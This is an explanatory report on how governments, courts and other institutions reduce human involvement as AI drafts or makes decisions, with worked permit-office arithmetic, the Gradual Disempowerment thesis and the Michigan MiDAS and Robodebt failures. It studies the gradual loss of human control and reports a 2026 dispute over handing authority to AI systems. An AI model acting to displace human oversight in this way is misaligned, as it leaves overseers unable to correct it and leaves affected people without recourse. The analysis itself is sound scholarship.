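# How institutions reduce human involvement when AI becomes the default in government, courts, media and science

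## How people are removed from a decision, step by step

Government offices, courts, newsrooms, scientific journals and conferences make large numbers of decisions, such as who gets a permit, how a dispute ends, which story runs and which paper appears. Until recently, people made most of these decisions one case at a time, sometimes with help from software that applied fixed rules. AI systems can now read a file, weigh it and write the decision, and institutions have begun to give them that work. Does dependence on AI let an institution manage with fewer people, or give people less influence over its decisions? Has any institution replaced human review with automated processing?

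People can be involved in a decision to different degrees, and engineers have long had scales for this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) by the user's role, from "operator" down to "observer". It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the system's capability. An office can use the same model to advise or to decide, so the number of people who stay involved does not depend only on how good the AI is.

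### Five arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a café owner asks the city for a permit to put six tables on the pavement. The rules require two metres of clear space for pedestrians. The owner's drawing shows slightly more than that, but it leaves out a bicycle rack that the city installed last spring.

When a permit officer decides alone, the officer reads the application, remembers the rack or asks for a photograph, and offers the owner four tables instead of six. The same person finds the facts, applies the rule and is responsible for the result.

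If AI advises, the officer still decides and writes the letter, but the file arrives with a summary and a recommendation, such as to grant the application because the plan meets the width rule. The officer's formal role changes little, but their thinking may change more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

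In the next arrangement, AI draft with human sign-off, the system writes the permit, including reasons and conditions, and the officer approves, edits or rejects it. The officer can now agree with one click, but disagreeing requires finding the missing rack and rewriting the draft.

Review by exception reduces human involvement further, because a person sees a case only if the system flags it or someone complains. The café's drawing looks complete, so the system does not flag it and the permit goes out overnight. An officer first opens the file three weeks later, after a wheelchair user who cannot get past the tables writes to the city. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a similar example in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in which a bank's software sets credit limits and no employee looks at a customer's case unless the customer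 challenges the outcome.

In the last step, no person handles the café's case. The system issues the permit and answers the wheelchair user, using the same faulty drawing for both. People can still change the rules or the software.

An automated decision is one that takes effect without anyone having examined the individual case. This includes every decision in the last arrangement and, in review by exception, every case that nobody flags or complains about, though legal definitions differ from this one.

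The Dutch student grants agency went through nearly the whole sequence before modern AI existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials there once knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and officials "merely pressed a button" to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. By the late 1990s students were increasingly entering the data themselves, and the typists' jobs were disappearing too. The system ran on fixed rules, so the case is evidence about institutions, not about the abilities of current AI. Each step prepared for the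 next, because the agency had to standardise the earlier parts of the process before it could automate a later one, and this left less for an official to judge.

Institutions usually automate decisions to clear backlogs, cut costs, decide faster and treat applicants more consistently. Backlogs are the most pressing motive where applications outrun staff. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Cost matters to any large agency, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions expects its algorithms for detecting benefit fraud to save up to £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Speed also benefits applicants, who may get an answer in minutes instead of weeks. Critics of automation sometimes underrate consistency.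 The old Dutch grants office, for example, could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

### Four measures

To tell which arrangement an office really has, it is more useful to look at staff numbers, minutes spent per case, how often staff override the AI, and who hears appeals than at job titles and flow charts.

Staff numbers are the easiest evidence to find and to misread. At the Dutch agency, form processors replaced officials who had assessed applications, so a headcount alone would not have shown the loss of human judgement.

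Minutes per case are a closer measure of the attention an applicant receives. US patent examiners provide unusually good evidence because each promotion cuts the hours they may spend on an application, by roughly 10% to 15% according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. A promotion may change more than the time allowed, but the pattern is consistent with hurried reading.

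Review can take less time without getting worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded, so a reviewer had to check the creditor's papers against a list of requirements. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%. The reviewers still checked the papers themselves, and the tool made this easier. A fall in review time is a warning sign, but someone has to look at the errors to tell whether review has got worse.

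The override rate is the share of machine outputs that the human reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate can mean either that the machine is nearly always right or that nobody is reading its outputs. To tell which, an office needs to know how many errors there were to find. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests slipping known anomalies into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch, in addition to recording override frequency and error detection rates (*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, 2026).

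Appeals should be judged by whether a person hears them and whether that person can re-examine the facts. The Dutch agency kept a few of its old-style officials to do this. But an appeal corrects only the errors that somebody notices and contests, and the café owner won't appeal against a permit that the city should have refused.

### What "a human reviews every case" leaves open

Many institutions can truthfully say that a person checks their AI output. According to the ICO, 84% of UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and 67% report significant checking. These answers do not show how long the checking takes or how often it leads to a change.

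Suppose the permit office makes 10,000 decisions a month with AI drafts and human sign-off, and the AI is wrong in 400 of them (4%). Reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each case catch 60% of the errors, so they correct 240 and miss 160. This takes about 3,333 hours a month, or 24 full-time officers if each has 140 hours a month for reviewing. Now suppose the office cuts review time to one minute per case and reviewers catch 10% of the errors, so they correct 40 and miss 360. This takes about 167 hours, a little more than one officer's month. The official description, "a human reviews every case", is still true, but human labour has fallen by 95% and the number of wrong decisions issued has more than doubled.

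These figures are invented, and the catch rates in particular could be quite different in a real office, but they illustrate why a manager might make the change in good faith. Careful review finds one error for every 14 hours of work and quick review finds one for every four, so quick review looks like an improvement when measured by errors found per hour. But careful review finds 200 more errors, each taking about 16 extra hours of an officer's time. That may be too much time for a decision about café tables, but it probably isn't for an accusation of benefit fraud.

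If a better AI system cut the error rate from 4% to 1.6%, the office could abolish review altogether and let through the same 160 errors as before. This is the strongest argument for removing people, and it is a serious one. Naito replies that, at least in fields where errors do severe harm, reviewers are disproportionately likely to miss errors once errors become rare, and that the number of failures still rises if the volume of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls.

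Review by exception can look even better in theory. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to simulate payment checks in the US food-aid programme. It mainly assumes that AI flags 80% of the detectable errors, that 80% of the flags point to real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. If those rates applied to the permit office and all 400 errors were detectable, officers would need to read only 400 flagged cases, at 20 minutes each. They would correct 256 errors in 133 hours, which beats careful review of every case. But if the system flagged only 20% of the errors, officers would correct 64 and miss 336.

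| Invented permit office, 10,000 decisions, 400 errors | Reviewer hours | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Override rate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, 20 minutes | 3,333 | 240 | 160 | 2.4% |
| Every case, 1 minute | 167 | 40 | 360 | 0.4% |
| Flagged cases only, 80% of errors flagged | 133 | 256 | 144 | 2.6% |
| Flagged cases only, 20% of errors flagged | 33 | 64 | 336 | 0.6% |

*As a share of all 10,000 decisions, if reviewers never change a correct one.

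Human review therefore depends on the AI flagging the case, and a system that overlooked the bicycle rack is unlikely to flag the file because of it. In the simulation, errors that the AI cannot detect go unflagged however well it flags the rest. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, checking the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the error target, while combining those checks with ordinary review brought 25.

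One-minute review is an example of nominal review, in which a person formally reviews a decision but has too little time, information or authority to change it. Time is the easiest of the three to calculate. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L the reviewer time needed per case, and C the reviewer time available. An office that has 1,000 hours for work that needs 3,333 must skip cases or skim them. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones a shortage by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured where the limit lies for a given office.

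A person who has time to review a decision may still lack the information or authority to change it. An officer who sees only the AI's summary cannot discover the rack, however long they have. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) reports that employment advisers in Poland had the formal power to override software that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overriding it.

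Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, can weaken a review that has all three. One way to measure it, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, is to record a person's judgement, show them the machine's answer, and count how often they switch from a correct judgement to a wrong output. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that earlier research is inconsistent on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, so the fall from 60% to 10% in the permit office should not be treated as a general rule.

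Review can be nominal without anyone intending to deceive. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment for its report *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. In one of its case studies, a manager trained to review every score reviews the "green" candidates carefully but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them, so only the green candidates get a human judgement.

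### When fewer staff means replacement

Suppose the permit office had 24 officers before it bought its AI system and has 14 two years later. Those two numbers are not enough to show that the AI replaced ten people.

The city may have cut the budget for reasons unrelated to AI. If the remaining officers still spend 20 minutes on each application and applicants now wait five months, AI has not taken over the missing work, which is not getting done. If the office still issues 10,000 decisions a month and officers spend a minute on each, AI has replaced human work, even if the city says it only assists the officers. The payroll might not shrink. All 24 officers could keep their jobs and spend their days on street inspections, and human involvement in the permits would have fallen just as far. An office may also add AI without reducing human work, if the same officers still spend 20 minutes reading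 each file and also receive an AI summary.

The cause is harder to identify when budget cuts and AI both play a part. For example, a city might cut staff to save money, then buy AI to clear the growing backlog. The budget caused the cuts, but the AI may be the reason nobody reverses them. Separating the two effects requires dates, case volumes and minutes per case from before and after the change.

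## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Suppose the permit office's AI system makes exactly as many mistakes as the officers it replaced, at a tenth of the cost. Measured by errors and waiting times, café owners are no worse off. But Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without them. If so, the café owners may still have lost something, because an office that can run without people has one less reason to serve them.

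Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of human influence. Explicit control covers deliberate ways of steering an institution, such as elections, laws, appeals and contracts. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep most of them willing to pay, work and serve. The researchers think people underrate implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. They fear a permanent loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, and they base their case on reasoning and historical comparison, without new measurements. But their premises apply just as well to a permit office or a court, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

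### Four premises

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions need human labour, compliance and support. A treasury needs people who earn wages and pay tax on them. A court needs judges, lawyers and witnesses, as well as losing parties who comply with the judgment. Culture needs people too, because a custom or a newspaper lasts only while somebody keeps it up and passes it on. The premise is empirical, and so far it has nearly always been true. An office whose output stayed the same through a long strike would be evidence against it.

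People whom an institution needs therefore have influence that no constitution grants them. A clerk can delay an order that looks unlawful, or show it to a journalist. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This influence mostly works in advance, because a minister who expects a refusal doesn't give the order, so researchers have few cases to count. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states funded mainly by oil, where rulers need less from taxpayers and tend to concede less to them.

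The historical evidence for this second premise is mixed. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and conceded them almost nothing. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and it still taxes wages heavily. People's influence seems to depend on whether they can safely withhold what the institution needs. The Dutch student grants agency needed its typists, but they made no decisions that they could have refused to make.

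The argument also requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. The evidence for this concerns particular tasks, and it changes every few months. The premise would fail if AI mostly made officials more productive and left as many of them in a position to object. It may need amending anyway, because an office that no longer relies on forty clerks relies on whoever runs its software. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, point out that outside vendors and standardised tools often constrain the terms on which governments adopt AI. A vendor's engineers may have more leverage over permits than the clerks had, but no particular reason to use it for café owners.

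The argument depends most on its last premise, that explicit control weakens along with implicit alignment, and this premise has the least evidence. Laws take effect through people. When a judge orders a ministry to stop, officials have to carry out the order, and when a parliament investigates, somebody has to remember why the ministry acted as it did. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to protect its citizens' representation. They also worry that AI systems may come to write and apply laws too complex for people to understand without help. An agency that had run for years with hardly any staff, and still obeyed the courts and changed course after elections, would be good evidence against the premise.

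### How dependence could grow in one office

The permit office could become dependent on AI through a series of sensible decisions, even if nobody there wants to exclude people. Some of these decisions would resemble things institutions have already done.

The office has five months of unopened applications, so it buys an AI system that drafts decisions, and by summer the backlog is gone. AI can speed up this kind of work, as it did in the trial on default judgments.

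Suppose permits now arrive within a day. Cafés that would never have bothered before start applying, AI tools fill in their forms, and the office soon handles 20,000 applications a month instead of 10,000. Naito reports a sudden surge in Japanese patent figures, but the idea that quick decisions would cause one is conjecture.

Officers retire, and the city doesn't replace them because the drafts need so little checking. The Dutch agency's loss of most of its old-style officials is a documented example. The effect on skill is less certain. Wuttke and colleagues theorize that automation can erode a government's own expertise without anyone intending it, but they do not measure this. The theory is plausible because officers presumably learn to suspect a missing bicycle rack by handling hundreds of dull applications, which an office would automate first.

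By now careful human review is scarce and expensive. With twice as many applications, 20-minute reviews would need about 48 full-time officers, but the office employs three, who do one-minute reviews. If each experienced officer can train two newcomers a year, and the newcomers can train others a year later, the office grows from three officers to nine, then 27, and does not reach 48 until the third year. All these numbers are invented, and a city might well hire from its neighbours unless they have automated too. The link is therefore conjecture, but the shortage is hard to avoid once applications have increased and staff have left.

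At the end of the chain, returning to human review becomes impractical. Wuttke and colleagues call this "dependency" and explain it with principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor. A principal wants a capable agent, but if the agent becomes much more capable than the principal, the principal can no longer judge the work or credibly threaten to take it back. Sunk costs and lost skills then keep the arrangement in place even if it performs badly or the public turns against it. For modern AI, this too is conjecture, and testing it would require records of institutions that tried to return to human review.

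Institutions can also interrupt this chain. Airlines automated much of flying long ago and still make pilots practise manual flying in simulators. A city could likewise give its officers a hundred random files a month without the AI draft, which would keep them practised in judging cases and let the city measure how often the system was wrong. This would take about 33 hours of work a month. Somebody would have to defend those hours at every budget meeting, which is hard when the drafts seem fine.

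### Judgement as the product

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that AI has already made one widely held view among economists out of date, namely that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgement as the scarce and valuable part. When a model ranks job applicants, drafts a legal brief or reviews papers for a scientific conference, it produces something that looks like competent judgement, at almost no extra cost per case.

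This matters more to courts and journals than cheap steel matters to a carmaker, because judgement is their product rather than an input. Courts produce rulings and journals certify research, and AI now offers a version of both. Lovén identifies four things that become scarce instead: verification; provenance, including which model and which human decisions shaped the judgement; legitimacy, the social authority to have a judgement accepted as final; and "integration capacity", the amount of delegated AI judgement an institution can absorb before its community stops treating its decisions as authoritative.

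On this account, people keep some influence even if machines do all the work. A court without clerks still needs people to accept its rulings. Kulveit and colleagues' first premise counts this acceptance as support, and the need for it is a form of implicit alignment that cheap labour does not remove. It gives the people the institution serves some leverage, though Lovén warns that the institution may not notice when it has used up its legitimacy. Papers and rulings can keep coming out while the community quietly turns to alternatives.

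How much leverage people have depends on whether they can leave. Scientists can stop reading a journal they no longer trust, but a person who depends on welfare payments cannot take the claim to a different state. Lovén accepts that the mechanism differs, and expects institutions that rely on enforcement to suffer backlogs and rule-gaming, and those that rely on reputation to lose the value of their endorsement. But a welfare office with a long backlog can carry on for years, so tolerance is a much weaker limit there.

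Professional licences show how an institution can still formally require people when it no longer needs them to do the work. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge. If a model produced the diagnosis or the calculation, it is unclear what the licence certifies. Lovén suggests that some licences could make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, which would at least give them a reason to read it.

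He also proposes ways to measure tolerance: how much AI use an institution discloses, how often the people it serves dissent, and how many choose a human-only service when they can. The permit office could track how many café owners ask for an officer. If the share rose from 5% to 30%, the city could take that as a warning that tolerance was falling. But if asking for an officer meant waiting five months, a low share would show only that owners wanted their permits before winter. Lovén calls such measures "lagging, but measurable". His article is an opinion piece and does not test them on any institution.

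### Trust and the feeling of control

One experiment comes fairly close to measuring this tolerance. Wuttke and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, covering tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned one of five versions. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine parts of it and brought practical benefits. The other three described the same benefits and added a paragraph about one drawback: the state coming to depend on AI and losing human capacity, decisions that people could not fully contest, or a system too opaque to assess.

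After every description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, and chose between more AI, less AI and the current amount. When the description mentioned only benefits, average trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a scale of 1 to 7. When any of the drawbacks was added, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Depending on the drawback, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI in government.

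After reading about dependency, 81.6% reported a lack of control. The paper gives 45.4% as the comparison for human officials, but it gives the same figure for the share who wanted more AI, so the averages are more reliable. An earlier test with 301 people checked whether the descriptions worked as intended. Those who read about dependency agreed much more strongly, by 1.57 points, that government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems".

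People who have just read a paragraph about losing control will tend to report feeling a loss of control. The study measures reactions to hypothetical arrangements within minutes, so it cannot show whether anyone's actual influence over government changed. The comparison was also uneven, because no version described human officials and then added a paragraph about lost files, arbitrary refusals or appeals that take two years. Such a paragraph might have lowered trust just as sharply.

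The result for the benefits-only version is harder to dismiss, because nothing in that text prompted people to feel powerless. Participants who read it trusted the government more but felt less in control of it, which complicates any attempt to gauge tolerance by asking people whether they trust an institution. Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which early efficiency wins support, AI use spreads, and people discover the drawbacks later. Their experiment imitates this discovery by telling people about the drawbacks, but only a study that followed the same citizens over several years could show whether the discovery happens.

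### Compared with what?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make a much stronger claim. Their paper *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, a free press and civic life. They mostly blame AI that works as intended, as Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* explains, so a more accurate model would not reassure them.

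Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the norms and roles of a field, not the organisations that embody them, and argue that AI damages institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand their thinking to a machine stop passing their skills on to the next generation. It removes the moments in a decision when somebody might reflect, object or change course. And it isolates people, who get used to a compliant machine and lose patience with colleagues and rules. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an office will no longer need the public, whereas Hartzog and Silbey worry more that no junior officer will be left inside it to point out that the two-metre rule makes no sense on a particular street.

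That loss is real, and it could easily fail to show up in a headcount or an error rate. But Hartzog and Silbey overstate their case when they argue that AI extinguishes the valuable features of institutions "at every turn". The assistant in the default judgment trial helped reviewers without replacing them, so how an office arranges the work evidently matters.

In an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that the argument that AI destroys institutions lacks a baseline. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, and say too little about how they work in practice. His best example is access to justice, where the realistic alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help at all for someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

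Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal site Jotwell, finds the question "somewhat beside the point". He values Hartzog and Silbey's attention to roles and norms, which a comparison of outputs would leave out. He also observes that the decay they describe began before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He attributes the disagreement partly to different views of risk. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits for each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the danger so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution. According to Jotwell, Perlman used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help draft his reply.

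Perlman's question deserves more weight than Horwitz gives it, because human judgement is often slow and inconsistent. An inventor's chance of a US patent, for example, depends partly on the examiner's latest promotion. Clerks can also use their discretion to obstruct lawful orders as well as to resist unlawful ones. In the American South before 1965, county registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll. A machine that applied one standard to everyone could have treated those citizens better if the registrars hadn't chosen the standard.

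This exposes a gap in the argument from need. An institution's dependence gives influence to the people it relies on, who may not be the people it governs. The county needed its registrars but not the applicants they turned away, and federal law, a form of explicit control, helped those applicants far more than anybody's goodwill did.

### Whether votes and laws are enough

Institutions already support many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners supply little labour and young children none, yet rich states spend heavily on both. Pensioners and parents can vote, and laws protect children, who cannot. If explicit control through votes and laws can secure this support for a third of the population, it might do so for everybody after automation.

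Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working adults and benefit from the workers' leverage. While economies still run mostly on human labour, nobody can observe explicit control operating alone, so the example cannot settle the matter. They also doubt that governments could keep people economically important just by passing laws, because companies that profit from replacing workers would have reason to spend those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, and success would give them more to spend. Lovén raises a related concern about elections, which give citizens equal votes on the assumption that they have roughly similar powers of reasoning. If these come to depend on which AI model a person can afford, some votes will be much better informed than others.

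Controls might instead be built into the AI itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, since both have to apply general language to cases that nobody foresaw. Legal systems have constrained judges through principles and precedents for centuries, and developers have begun to train models on written principles in a comparable way. A permit system that followed the law closely would not favor relatives or let mood affect its decisions. Whether it would refuse an unlawful instruction from the mayor depends on how its developers trained it, and the mayor may help choose the developer.

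Explicit control looks strongest in a single office. A city council can decide that every refused café owner gets a hearing before a human officer, and can pay for enough officers whether or not issuing permits requires them. The rule needs that staff because an appeal that nobody has time to hear is worth little, as people discovered when benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia automated accusations against them. The argument from need gives a reason to expect the staff to disappear unless somebody keeps choosing to pay for them, a choice the council never had to make when the office could not issue permits without officers.

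### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about how much authority AI should have. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry held a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society, and he urged his listeners to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

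The argument became heated on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to the humans in them. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

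Mills reports the argument that if AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show they are safer.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that unnamed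 rivals used phrases about human control without substantially changing what they built. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical of all of them, arguing that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted and have no better plan.

None of this is evidence about what institutions have done, and the claims about Anthropic's staff rest on unnamed sources. But the dispute reflects a disagreement found throughout the subject. Amodei's defence relies on a distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the distinction will hold. Issuing a permit or assessing a tax return is a task that falls short of governing society, but a city government consists largely of such tasks. A city could delegate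 most of its everyday power without ever voting to do so, by handing over each task on its merits.

The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because a self-driving car takes its passengers where they ask to go, while a permit system decides whether applicants get what they ask for and sometimes ought to refuse them. Even an excellent record of accuracy would not settle who should be able to overrule its decisions.

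## Benefit agencies that automated accusations in Michigan and Australia

Two public agencies have already taken staff out of decisions about individual people on a large scale, and official inquiries later recorded what happened. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare department used averaged income to claim debts from people. Both systems applied fixed rules written by people and did not use modern AI. But like the Dutch student grants system, they show how an institution may behave, in this case when it can accuse people without anyone reading their files.

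### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors in 2011 and opened it to claimants in October 2013. The agency wanted the software to settle as many parts of a claim as possible, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court. A state report quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) described the system as designed to operate "without human intervention".

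When the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and room for a statement. A logic tree, a chain of if-then rules, then decided the case. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to answer. An earlier appeal ruling, published by vLex, sets out the allegations of people who sued the agency. They said they had ten days to reply, and that the questionnaires went to online accounts many of them no longer used, because the software was checking claims up to six years old.

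The claimant then had 30 days to protest, and the agency reviewed the finding only if they did. Otherwise the finding became final, and the agency could demand the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the original amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency's rule for comparing wage reports did particular damage. Claimants reported their wages by the week, but employers reported them by the quarter, and the agency spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a welder earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no wages. Spread over 13 weeks, the $6,000 comes to about $462 a week, so all seven reports look false.

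A timely protest did not always stop the agency from taking money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website, but the state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. When the agency eventually reviewed the information he had supplied, it found that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing. In September 2015 it declared its earlier findings "null and void", and later returned his money.

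### The layoffs came first

In August and October 2012, a year before MiDAS opened, the agency laid off 432 people, about a third of its workforce, and kept about 800 (Wyant 2012, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*). Bridge Michigan concludes that the software in essence "replaced human beings". According to an article filed with the Maryland General Assembly, one of the project's aims was to remove more than 400 workers.

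At the time, the agency attributed the layoffs to falling unemployment. The 432 workers laid off included 177 temporary staff hired during the recession, and CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) also attributed the cuts to the improving economy. Falling unemployment and the new software may each explain part of the cuts, since managers who expected the software had less reason to keep experienced staff. But the agency was already failing to keep up with its work. In August 2012 it answered fewer than 10% of the more than one million calls to its customer service lines.

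The layoffs alone therefore do not prove that software replaced people, but the handling of fraud cases is stronger evidence. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS settled about 40,000 of them without an investigator. When the agency switched off this automation, it gave the same work to trained staff.

### Checking the 93%

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from the state's first review, which Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that reviewers rechecked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93.5% of those rechecked.

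The final review covered far more cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) reports on 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 penalties that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the other 22,589, which it had referred to an investigator.

| Michigan fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
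|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff involved, interim count (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final review (August 2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%, because 93% and 44% come from different reviews and comparing them exaggerates the gap. If the final total includes the entire first batch, reviewers reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases, so the first batch was not typical.

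Even the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure what investigators contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Claimants who never saw the questionnaire received an automatic finding, so the computer-only group probably includes many people with a good explanation that nobody had heard. Investigators may also have received cases with more evidence. The agency said only that these cases had "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a single click to a thorough investigation.

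A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the final review, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the person had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed for. The percentages cover only people whom the agency accused, so they do not measure how often MiDAS handled ordinary claims correctly.

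The people involved in the process often applied the same bad rule as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the interim reversals of cases handled by staff, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the reversal rate in that batch would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%. This estimate is rough because reviewers reversed such findings whenever an employer did not supply weekly figures, and some of those claimants may have been working. But it suggests that correcting the rule could have prevented more false accusations than adding investigators who kept applying it.

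Judges and staff who reviewed contested cases confirmed an even smaller share of fraud findings. Michigan's Auditor General reported that judges upheld 8% of the findings they heard. In 2015, staff rechecked 7,328 cases that the agency had withdrawn from the hearing system and confirmed fraud in 582, also about 8% (FOX 17, 2015). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these rates probably understate how accurate the findings were overall.

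The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The final review implies that about 44,000 findings were reversed, and some people had more than one, so the estimate is plausible if every reversal counts as a false accusation.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's scheme, publicly known as Robodebt, averaged income over a year, although a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office held annual totals, which the Department of Human Services compared with fortnightly earnings.

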